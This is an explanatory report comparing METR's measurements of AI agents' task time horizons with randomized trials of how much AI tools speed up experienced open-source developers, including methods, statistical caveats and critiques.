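# Whether measured developer uplift keeps pace with AI benchmark progress

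## What are developer uplift and task horizons, and how fast have horizons grown?

Developer uplift is how much more a software developer gets done with artificial intelligence (AI) than without it. A time horizon, or task horizon, describes the AI working alone. It is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI agent can be expected to complete about half the time. An AI agent here means a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files and try again after an error. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has tried to measure both uplift and time horizons. By its measurements, the time horizon of leading models grew from about an hour in early 2025 to about a working week in late 2026. This growth doesn't show whether developers who use those models have sped up on a similar scale, because no developer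 works with the AI during the benchmark.

### How a trial measures uplift

We can't directly compare a developer using AI with "the same developer without it" on the same bug, because the developer would already know the fix on the second attempt. A trial instead averages over many tasks. Developers list their tasks, and a random draw decides whether they may use AI tools for each one. The tasks done without AI form the no-AI condition, which is equivalent to the control group in a medical trial.

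The draw has to be random because developers left to themselves do not choose at random. They hand the AI the jobs that suit it and keep the awkward ones, or the other way round if they are desperate, and a comparison of average times would then mix up the effect of the tool with the difference between the jobs. Random assignment spreads easy and hard tasks over both arms in roughly equal shares, given enough tasks. What remains between the two averages is the effect of permission to use AI, plus noise. (Permission is not quite the same as use: a developer in the AI arm may leave the tool closed.)

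Results usually come as a change in task time, the percentage by which AI lengthens or shortens a task. For comparison with a benchmark the more convenient form is the speed multiplier, the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI:

speed multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 + change in task time)

The speed multiplier is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, so a value above 1 means AI saves time. The result of METR's first trial, in early 2025, was a +19% change in task time, which gives 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84. A change of −18% gives 1 ÷ 0.82, or 1.22. Percentage changes in time are easy to misread because speed doesn't change by the same percentage. Developers whose tasks take 19% longer work 16% slower. Cutting time by 50% gives a multiplier of 2, by 80% a multiplier of 5, and by 90% a multiplier of 10, so going from an 80% cut to a 90% cut doubles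 a developer's speed. Time horizons also grow by multiplication, so the two trends are best compared using multipliers for both.

Comparing uplift with task horizons matters because uplift feeds directly into AI R&D acceleration, which is how much faster AI research and development goes because researchers use AI. Much of the work of building a new model is software work, so if developers speed up, the next model may arrive sooner, though not in proportion, since experiments also need chips and time to run. AI companies have tied safety commitments to this acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets the threshold at overall capabilities progress of twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with the automation of research as a plausible cause. Anthropic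 wrote in a securities filing in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

Benchmarks cost less than uplift trials. METR pays people once to establish how long its tasks take and can reuse those timings for every new model, while an uplift trial has to pay skilled developers again for each generation of tools. If horizons tracked uplift closely, a company or a regulator could use them to estimate how much AI speeds up developers without running a trial.

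### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Most came from HCAST, a collection of software problems that take a person between one minute and 30 hours. Seven were eight-hour machine-learning engineering problems from RE-Bench, and 66 were single steps in a developer's day that take between one and 30 seconds. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data between two formats by inferring the rules from examples takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

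METR then timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average, as they did the tasks as fast as they could. The study calls these people "baseliners" and used more than 800 of their attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would raise the ordinary mean. For 21 HCAST tasks, no times were available, so the researchers used their own estimates.

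Then the agents attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study and six in METR's later work. A program scores each run, and METR converts every score to success or failure. METR gives large families of similar tasks less weight so that a model that is good at one family does not gain too much from it.

Plotted against task length, an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes:

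probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, σ(x) is the function 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), and h and β are fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%, which is h × e^(−1.39/β).

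Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With a ratio of five, β is about 0.86, so an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour should succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, about 36% of two-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. Its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, and it still fails often on tasks well under an hour. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's horizons for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A developer deciding which tasks to hand over without supervision would care more about the 80% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) presents the gap between the two horizons as a qualification to its otherwise favorable account of the method, which puts very different kinds of task on a single scale.

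METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, addresses two common misreadings. First, the hours in a two-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long the agent works. On tasks that agents complete, they are typically several times faster than people. Second, the 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The 50% therefore mostly reflects a mixture of tasks a model can do and tasks it cannot, and a task's length gives only limited help in predicting whether the model can do it.

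### The trend and its revisions

To estimate the growth rate, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The models ranged from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3 in 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. o3 was further above the line than chance would easily explain, which hinted that growth was speeding up.

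In January 2026 METR replaced the suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 was about 196 days on both suites, partly because the earliest data points were carried over from the old one. The doubling time from 2023 on was 165.3 days on the old suite and 130.8 on the new one (interval 107 to 161). From 2024 on it was 88.6 days.

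Those gaps are large when compounded. A doubling every 207 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.4 in a year, one every 131 days by about 7, and one every 89 days by about 17. A good part of the revision to the post-2023 doubling time came from the change in tasks. The new suite cut METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper even though the models are the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The new doubling time falls inside the old one's confidence interval, but METR noted that this is only weak reassurance, because the interval allows for an entirely fresh set of tasks and most of these were the same.

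The suite then became too easy for the newest models. METR staff wrote in the *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken contractors eight hours or less, and models were starting to finish nearly all of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, revisits a January forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. Within weeks of that forecast, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra did not take that figure literally but judged the forecast much too conservative. On May 8, 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

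*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new suite, TH2, on November 20, 2026. Its tasks would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology outlet The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human work week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between the two recent rates on Time Horizon 1.1, so horizons appear to be growing about as fast on the longer tasks as on the shorter ones. The original paper had extrapolated its trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from one work week in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, models would get there around mid-2027.

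The table gives 50% horizons for models that powered the tools in the uplift trials, and for one newer model. The first three rows come from METR's January release, the Opus 4.6 row from Cotra, and the GPT-6 Astra row from Faisal.

| Model | Original suite | Later suite | 95% interval on the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min (1.1) | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min (1.1) | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
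| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min (1.1) | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | about 12 h (1.1) | 5.3 h to 66 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | about a work week (TH2) | – |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in its fitting in March 2026, after the January release, so the first three rows may differ slightly from the figures now on its page. The difference is small compared with the intervals.

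### How far to trust the numbers

Those intervals reflect real uncertainty. In a METR note answering critics nine months after the 2025 paper, one of its main authors wrote that the "true" horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 might be 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours, and that it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the last one. The growth rate is more certain than any single model's horizon, because if a suite's tasks are easy for their length, every model's horizon rises together and the growth rate hardly changes.

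ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by treating the human times as uncertain instead of exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but individual horizon estimates were much less stable. Counting the baseliners' failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The slope could also still be biased if METR's stronger baseliners did the harder tasks, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they should and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle this.

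METR's own staff have a similar worry. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. Recent models' horizons depend on those tasks, so a consistent error in the estimates could make the acceleration of 2025 look bigger or smaller than it was. According to Faisal, human times in TH2 are also mostly estimates. This seems hard to fix because timing a week-long task properly means paying several experts for a week each, and some of them will fail the task.

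Because there are few tasks at the top of the range, each one also has a large effect on a model's measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that then determined the ranking of leading models, many of them cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises. One or two extra successes there would noticeably raise a model's horizon, and AI companies train their models on just those kinds of problem. The critic argues that the chart measures what the companies already work on, and so may not carry over to the rest of a developer's job, but does not accuse anyone of targeting the chart. METR's author largely concedes the argument, since anything a program can grade can also be used for training. To avoid tasks that favor the models, METR would have to build more realistic exercises than the companies do, "which is hard".

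Each doubling of the time horizon does not represent the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The relationship is mostly linear, but their curve is nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, which means a half-hour task is hardly harder for an AI than a two-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth from GPT-4's horizon of around four minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's of an hour fell within this easier range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but their result suggests that equal increases on the chart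 should not be expected to bring equal gains in uplift. METR's author had already said that a more flexible curve would be better, but gave practical reasons for the simple one, including that there were too few tasks to support more parameters and that the analysis already needs some 300,000 fits.

If the tasks resembled developers' daily work, I think the most serious limit on the comparison with uplift would be statistical.

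METR's tasks do not closely resemble real software work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Performance on the messier half improved about as fast as on the cleaner half, which gives some support to the measured growth rate. But even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, and METR later found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

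The baseliners were also new to the code, whereas developers usually know the code they work on. Kwa and colleagues tried agents on a small set of real changes to METR's own software and timed both outside contractors and the code's maintainers on the same changes. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. If the ratio between contractors' and maintainers' times held generally, a one-hour horizon would correspond to 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's work. The sample is small and the ratio surely varies by project, but the maintainers' greater speed matters a good deal for a trial whose participants know their code well. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours.

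Horizons can differ by orders of magnitude between types of work. METR found that horizons for mathematics were broadly similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. METR says it does not know why.

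The November 2026 update addressed some of this with tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored them. In another, models graded philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models did worse than people at grading the arguments. It also says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The newer grade is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the evaluations were useful, and it suggests the models fell only slightly short. Models are improving at this kind of work, but there are too few tasks to estimate a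 doubling time yet.

Some critics go further and say that the chart is badly misleading about real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared it with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' tasks. At 80% success, horizons were 33 times shorter at OpenAI and 41 times shorter at Google than the chart would imply. The exact multiples deserve little weight, because the chart's side of the comparison is extrapolated from a different index of AI capability, not taken from METR's measurements of the same models. The evidence that some gap exists is much stronger. OpenAI reported one itself, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's own capability index, met the research group's employee standard on its real tasks.

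METR's author claims that horizons have grown exponentially on software and research tasks, at a rate that can be estimated reasonably well from the data. This is narrower than the claim critics attack, and it does not imply that people can hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and METR's suite is too small to measure a horizon at that level. Doubling the horizon also does not double the share of work that AI takes over, since a model that needs help half as often may need more of it each time. The author wrote that converting a horizon into a speedup would require knowing how long a person spends prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand, which takes screen recordings or logs from the code editor.

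## What did the first trial with experienced developers find in early 2025?

METR recorded developers' screens during its first uplift trial, which ran from February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that the trial's 16 developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI than when they could not. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

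### Developers, tasks and tools

Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI speeds programmers up, but they often used set exercises. In one, by Peng and colleagues, programmers wrote a very basic web server and could see the automatic tests it had to pass. Language models were probably trained on a lot of similar code. Other studies followed people doing their real work, but counted lines of code, saved changes ("commits") or proposals to merge a change into a project ("pull requests"). AI can raise all of these counts without anyone getting more done, for instance by writing wordier code. METR instead had developers define each task before anyone knew whether they could use AI on it, and then measured how long the task took.

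The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years and made an average of 1,500 commits. The projects were about ten years old on average, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code, and included scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the Haskell programming language. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. It stopped collecting work from three others and left them out of the results, two because their projects had paused and one for widespread cheating.

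Each developer listed real bug fixes, new features and other tasks, breaking the larger ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They estimated how long each task would take with AI and without it. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Otherwise, they could use ordinary search engines but no generative AI. Developers were allowed to use AI on 136 of the 246 tasks and not on the other 110. The tasks took two hours on average.

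Most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. METR supplied subscriptions and a half-hour introductory call. Developers usually used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were close to the best models available at the time. In *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, Goedecke counted the choice of models as a strength, because so many studies of AI had relied on GPT-4o or even older models.

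The developers logged their own active time, including time spent on changes reviewers requested. An AI-written change that looks finished but then fails review therefore adds to the recorded time. The projects' reviewers also held work in both arms to the same high standards, which kept quality roughly equal.

### How the researchers estimated the effect

The simplest estimate divides the average time with AI by the average time without. It gives a change in task time of +34%. But the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the tasks in the other arm. A gap of that size easily arises by chance, and it makes AI look worse than it was. Becker and colleagues corrected for it with a regression:

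log T = α + β × A + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took. A is 1 if the coin flip assigned the task to the group where AI was allowed, and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's advance estimate of how long the task would take without AI, and ε is the variation not explained by the other terms. The researchers estimated α, β and δ from the data.

The logarithm is there because tasks ran from minutes to many hours, and AI presumably saves or adds time in proportion to the size of the task. On a logarithmic scale, a proportional change is a fixed amount, so one number, β, can describe the effect on both small and large tasks. The logarithm also keeps a few very long tasks from dominating the result. The proportional change in task time is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.174 means tasks took about 19% longer.

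The advance estimate F stands in for difficulty. Most of the variation in task times has nothing to do with AI, because some tasks are bigger than others, and a regression that accounts for this can measure the effect of AI more precisely. Developers had to make the estimate before the coin toss, because if they had already known whether they could use AI, their estimates might have included part of the effect that the researchers wanted to measure. The coefficient δ allows for estimates that are informative but not exactly proportional to the real times.

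Because A records only whether AI use was allowed, a task counts as AI-allowed even if the developer never opened an AI tool, which makes the measured effect slightly smaller.

METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as +2% to +39%. As a speed multiplier, this is 0.98 to 0.72, so the data are consistent with anything from a barely noticeable slowdown to a severe one. Becker and colleagues got similar results from other versions of the regression, and +20% after excluding 25 early tasks that they had randomized by a different method. The interval widened somewhat when they resampled developers as well as tasks, to allow for the possibility that another 16 developers might have behaved differently. Because the original interval starts at +2%, it would not have to widen much to include zero. The trial provides decent evidence of a slowdown among these developers, but much weaker evidence of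 its size.

### The gap between believed and measured speed

Before the results were in, METR also offered 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts money to predict them accurately. Everyone expected AI to save time.

| Source of the figure | Change in task time | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast, before each task | −24% | 1.32 |
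| Developers' belief, after the trial | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25 divided by 0.84). Still, their forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times in both arms. They also had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save a third of the time or more, and the slowdown was larger on tasks where they expected smaller savings.

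The developers still believed in a speedup after weeks of logging their own hours, most likely because they misjudged how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, which they could not observe. They seem to have known how long their tasks actually took. The +19% comes from the times they logged themselves, and when Joel Becker, the paper's first author, and his colleagues used the length of the screen recordings instead, the slowdown on the same tasks was 25%, against 24% from the logs. In *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, McKenzie, who is also a programmer, suggested to Becker that developers lose their sense of time when they are absorbed in work, but given how closely the logs match the recordings, this probably isn't the main explanation.

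The developers' 24% figure comes from separate forecasts for every task, while their 20% figure comes from a single exit survey question about the whole trial. Because of this, the difference between them isn't evidence that developers learned from experience. The distinction matters little, since both figures are so far from the measured one.

METR (2025) explained in a note on how it presents research that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a sturdier finding than the slowdown, both statistically and because it seemed likelier to hold in other settings. METR considered leading with that finding and playing down the slowdown. It decided against this partly because the slowdown was in tension with its own work on time horizons, which made the slowdown more important to report.

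Steve Newman, who reviewed the paper for METR, drew the same main lesson in his newsletter, Second Thoughts, that people who report that AI has sped them up might be wrong. Becker was more careful in the interview with McKenzie. Because the experiment was so small, he would call self-reports unreliable but not systematically too optimistic. Either way, asking researchers how much faster they work is a weak way to measure AI R&D acceleration.

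### What the screen recordings and the list of causes showed

Becker told McKenzie that when the data first came in, the team thought the result could not be true. Developers were always free to close the AI tool, so in principle being allowed to use it should not have slowed them down. The researchers searched many hours of recordings for a fault in the experiment and mostly saw developers doing reasonable things.

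The researchers had 143 hours of video labeled by hand, at a resolution of about ten seconds, and kept 84 hours from 74 tasks after removing faulty or doubtful recordings. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code, reading and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. They also spent somewhat more time doing nothing visible on screen. The labelers started with the shorter recordings, so these shares may not hold for long tasks.

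Becker and colleagues then went through 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They judged five likely, ten unclear and six unlikely. These are the five likely ones:

| Likely cause | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Too much optimism about AI | Developers expected a saving before the tasks and still believed in one afterwards |
| Developers knew the code very well | The slowdown was larger on tasks they had much experience with, or could do from memory |
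| Large, complex projects | Developers described agents making stray edits in unrelated parts of the code |
| Unreliable AI output | Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% said they often made major changes to its code |
| Unwritten knowledge about the project | Developers said the AI missed context that no file contained, such as an odd case that old data required |

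Four of the factors explain why AI did so little for these tasks, while the fifth, optimism, explains why the developers kept using it anyway. Familiarity, project size and unwritten knowledge overlap heavily, since a developer who has looked after a large project for years knows a great deal that the AI cannot look up. Developers' comments are consistent with this. One developer, who had never used a particular feature of the version-control system Git, thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said that an agent could not possibly beat the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized piece of code.

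None of this is proof. The trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably, and the researchers warn against relying on any single piece of evidence. Subgroup estimates varied widely in their own checks. The slowdown was 21% among developers who finished every task they had committed to, and 42% among those who finished all their no-AI tasks, whether or not they finished the others.

Two of the possible causes with unclear evidence would change what the result means. Developers may have done more on each task because AI made extras easier to add, in which case some of the added time would have gone into added work. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour with AI, though this could be chance (p = 0.16), and more lines don't necessarily mean more functionality. Developers who said that AI had made their tasks grow had a smaller slowdown than the others, which counts against this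 explanation. Some developers may also have been happy to work more slowly if the work was more comfortable. Several found work with AI less tiring, and 69% went on using Cursor after the trial. If they did accept lower speed for comfort, the slowdown is real but partly a choice.

The researchers found little support for more mundane explanations of the slowdown. Developers mostly used the leading models. They didn't use AI in only 16.4% of the labeled recordings where it was allowed, and they broke the rules in 3 of the 54 recordings where it was not. Those who used a comparable editor in both conditions still had a 24% slowdown.

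### One participant's account

One of the 16 developers, the sole active maintainer of jsdom, later wrote about the experience. jsdom reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript and has about a million lines of code. The maintainer spent about 31 hours on the trial over weekends in March and April 2025.

Two tasks on which AI was allowed took much longer than estimated. Finding out why a test sometimes ran for more than a minute took over four hours instead of 30 minutes, and writing a large batch of tests took more than four hours instead of one. The maintainer did not blame the AI for either overrun. Estimates were too high for some tasks and too low for others whether or not AI was allowed, and either task might have taken even longer without AI.

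When writing tests, the agent ignored style conventions that it could have copied from dozens of neighboring files, so the maintainer had to keep checking its work and rewriting the prompt. With a good enough prompt, it would write three or four usable tests in a row, then go wrong in some bizarre way and need restarting. It also did badly at implementing web standards, which should suit a language model because they read almost like code. The models tended to write from memory of older versions, and one produced a long argument for adding a constant that the current standard does not contain.

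The maintainer wrote that getting the agent to do repetitive work was more fun than doing it by hand, but probably not faster. On the no-AI tasks, the maintainer just wrote code for a familiar project, and being recorded discouraged distraction. This is only one person's account, but it includes most of the causes the researchers considered likely and helps show how a slower method could feel faster.

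### Objections and the authors' replies

Sixteen developers is a small sample. In the conference talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker (2025) said that a study of this size should change people's beliefs only modestly, and that METR was continuing the experiment and planning larger ones. Each developer worked in both conditions, which kept fast and slow developers from ending up in different arms. But the interval covers only the noise within this one trial. Another trial with different projects, rates of pay or kinds of task could produce a different result even with the same AI.

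The most common objection was that the developers hadn't yet learned to use Cursor. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, pointed out that 56% of them had never used it. He thought the trial mainly measured developers who were still early in a steep learning curve, and noted that the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did get faster.

Nate Rush, one of the paper's two lead authors, replied to Willison that some earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more practice than these developers. He added that more than 90% of the developers had used language models before, and that until the result came out, outside reviewers had worried about prompting skill, not skill with Cursor. The expert forecasters had also known how much experience the developers had and were still far too optimistic. Rush also argued that heavy users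 of AI may become worse at working without it, and would then show a larger speedup even though the AI had added nothing. He accepted that some skills may come only after hundreds of hours of practice, which the trial could not test.

The trial's data give little support to the learning-curve argument. The slowdown was about the same when up to the first eight of each developer's AI-allowed tasks were excluded, and it did not clearly shrink over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. One experienced Cursor user was faster with AI, but after publication a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down. When Becker and colleagues included both developers in the most experienced group, the group's speedup fell from roughly 25% to roughly zero. The jsdom maintainer, who had hardly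 used agents before, also doubted that lack of practice was the problem, because the agent was easy to learn. Still, two people are too few to establish the effect of long experience, and the researchers list it among the causes that remain unclear.

Willison's other explanation was that the developers already knew the code so well, which the authors had also named as a likely cause. This limits which developers the result applies to, but doesn't make the measurement wrong for those in the trial. The authors say their results are consistent with AI greatly speeding up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Becker told McKenzie that the setting was "extremely weird", and interesting for the same reasons. Few programmers are among the top contributors to a huge old system, though many work on old systems.

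Hourly pay could also have encouraged developers to dawdle. Becker replied that ordinary employment has the same incentive and that the recordings showed no persuasive evidence of dawdling. A bonus for each finished task could have led developers to split up their tasks or lower their standards. Dawdling could explain the result only if it was worse when AI was allowed, and the extra idle time in the recordings leaves that possible.

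The authors themselves worried that people who depend heavily on AI might not sign up for a trial where they couldn't use it for half their tasks. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they would probably not join again for that reason.

### A baseline for early 2025

The developers finished most of their tasks in February and March 2025, when agents that work inside a code editor were only months old. They mainly worked with the AI on one task at a time. The jsdom maintainer would now give each AI-allowed task to a separate agent, run them all at once, and review each one's work in turn, so that one stuck agent would not delay the other tasks. The trial cannot show how that would have affected the result. Becker and colleagues warn that it also does not show that AI slows down most developers, or rule out that better use of the same models would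 have helped. The trial also does not rule out speedups for the same developers with later models, which Becker and colleagues thought quite possible.

The speed multiplier of 0.84 is best read as a baseline for experienced maintainers using models like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about an hour. METR told participants in their instructions that it wanted to know when models might greatly speed up AI research and set off a feedback loop. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the method "promising for early warning of AI R&D automation". Becker mentioned another advantage over benchmarks, that a speed multiplier has no maximum score. Models can saturate a benchmark, as they later did with METR's suite, but a developer's speedup can keep rising from two times to three or four.

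The first trial's margin of error indicates how sensitive such a warning would be. If METR ran a second trial of the same size and precision, the two speed multipliers would have to differ by about 25% before chance became an unlikely explanation, so small improvements would go unnoticed. But even on METR's original, slower trend, time horizons were more than tripling each year. If uplift grew at anything like that rate, a trial repeated after a year would almost certainly detect it. METR began a second trial in August 2025 to follow AI's effect on developers over time.

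## What changed when the trial was repeated with newer tools and more developers?

In METR's second trial, ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks when they could use AI, and 47 newcomers took 4% less. Both margins of error include zero, but METR thinks both figures understate the benefit because some developers would not work without AI or withheld tasks they wanted to use it for. The change from a 19% slowdown in the first trial to an 18% saving among returning developers is still somewhat larger than chance would easily produce. It amounts to about half a doubling in speed, over a period in which time horizons doubled once or twice.

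### The second trial and its two estimates

METR started the second trial in August 2025, kept the basic design of the first, and published the results in February 2026. According to METR (2026), the 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. That is about 14 tasks each, compared with 15 in the first trial, so the extra data came from having more developers.

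The newcomers' projects were more varied than those in the first trial and included smaller, less mature ones, some of them closer to "greenfield" work, where little code exists yet. METR paid $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate. In the first trial, most developers used an assistant inside their code editor, but during 2025 more and more open-source developers took up Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These agents can complete a task from a written instruction, running commands and tests while the developer does something else.

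| Group | Change in task time | Confidence interval | Speed multiplier | Interval for the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

The returning developers' results are consistent with anything from a slight slowdown to a speedup of 1.6 times. The newcomers' range is much narrower, and an average speedup above about 1.2 times is unlikely on the tasks they submitted. That is far below the very high speedups some developers reported to METR for themselves.

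Some readers took the 18% as a finding about AI in general. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) objected to posts announcing an "18% productivity boost" because METR had called the data unreliable. (Those posts also got the arithmetic wrong, since taking 18% less time means working 22% faster.) Bowley added that the trial covers only individual contributors working on their own tasks, which is a narrow part of software delivery. In a company, a developer who finishes sooner may wait longer for a colleague's review.

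METR's February announcement called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any increase in speedup since early 2025, though METR thought an increase likely. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February put it more strongly, saying the new data suggest recent models "cause material acceleration". The announcement's wording fits the numbers better, because both groups' intervals include zero. METR's belief in an increase also rests on conversations with participants, and its own first trial is a reason to be wary of what participants report.

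### What else changed besides the models

Within each trial, the random draw isolates the effect of allowing AI. No random draw decided who took part in which trial, so a difference between the trials can come from anything that changed in the meantime, and a lot did:

- The first trial's developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, while the second began in the month OpenAI released GPT-5.
- Agents had become able to work unattended for longer, which lets a developer run several at once.
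- Developers had more practice with AI tools.
- Lower pay probably affected who signed up and which tasks they offered.
- Most of the people and projects were new.

The comparisons that the published figures allow each hold some of these fixed. The last column divides one group's speed multiplier by the other's.

| Comparison | What stays roughly the same | What differs | Ratio of multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
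| Returning developers against the first trial | People, and presumably their projects | Models, tools, practice, pay, choice of tasks | 1.45 (1.05 to 2.00) |
| New developers against the first trial | The basic design | All of those, plus people and projects | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.51) |
| Returning against new developers, second trial | Period, pay, available tools | People, projects, experience of the first trial | 1.17 (0.86 to 1.59) |

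The intervals follow from METR's own. On a logarithmic scale, the first trial's interval extends 0.155 either side of its estimate and the returning developers' extends 0.282. If the errors are independent, their squares add:

log 1.45 ± √(0.155² + 0.282²) = 0.372 ± 0.322

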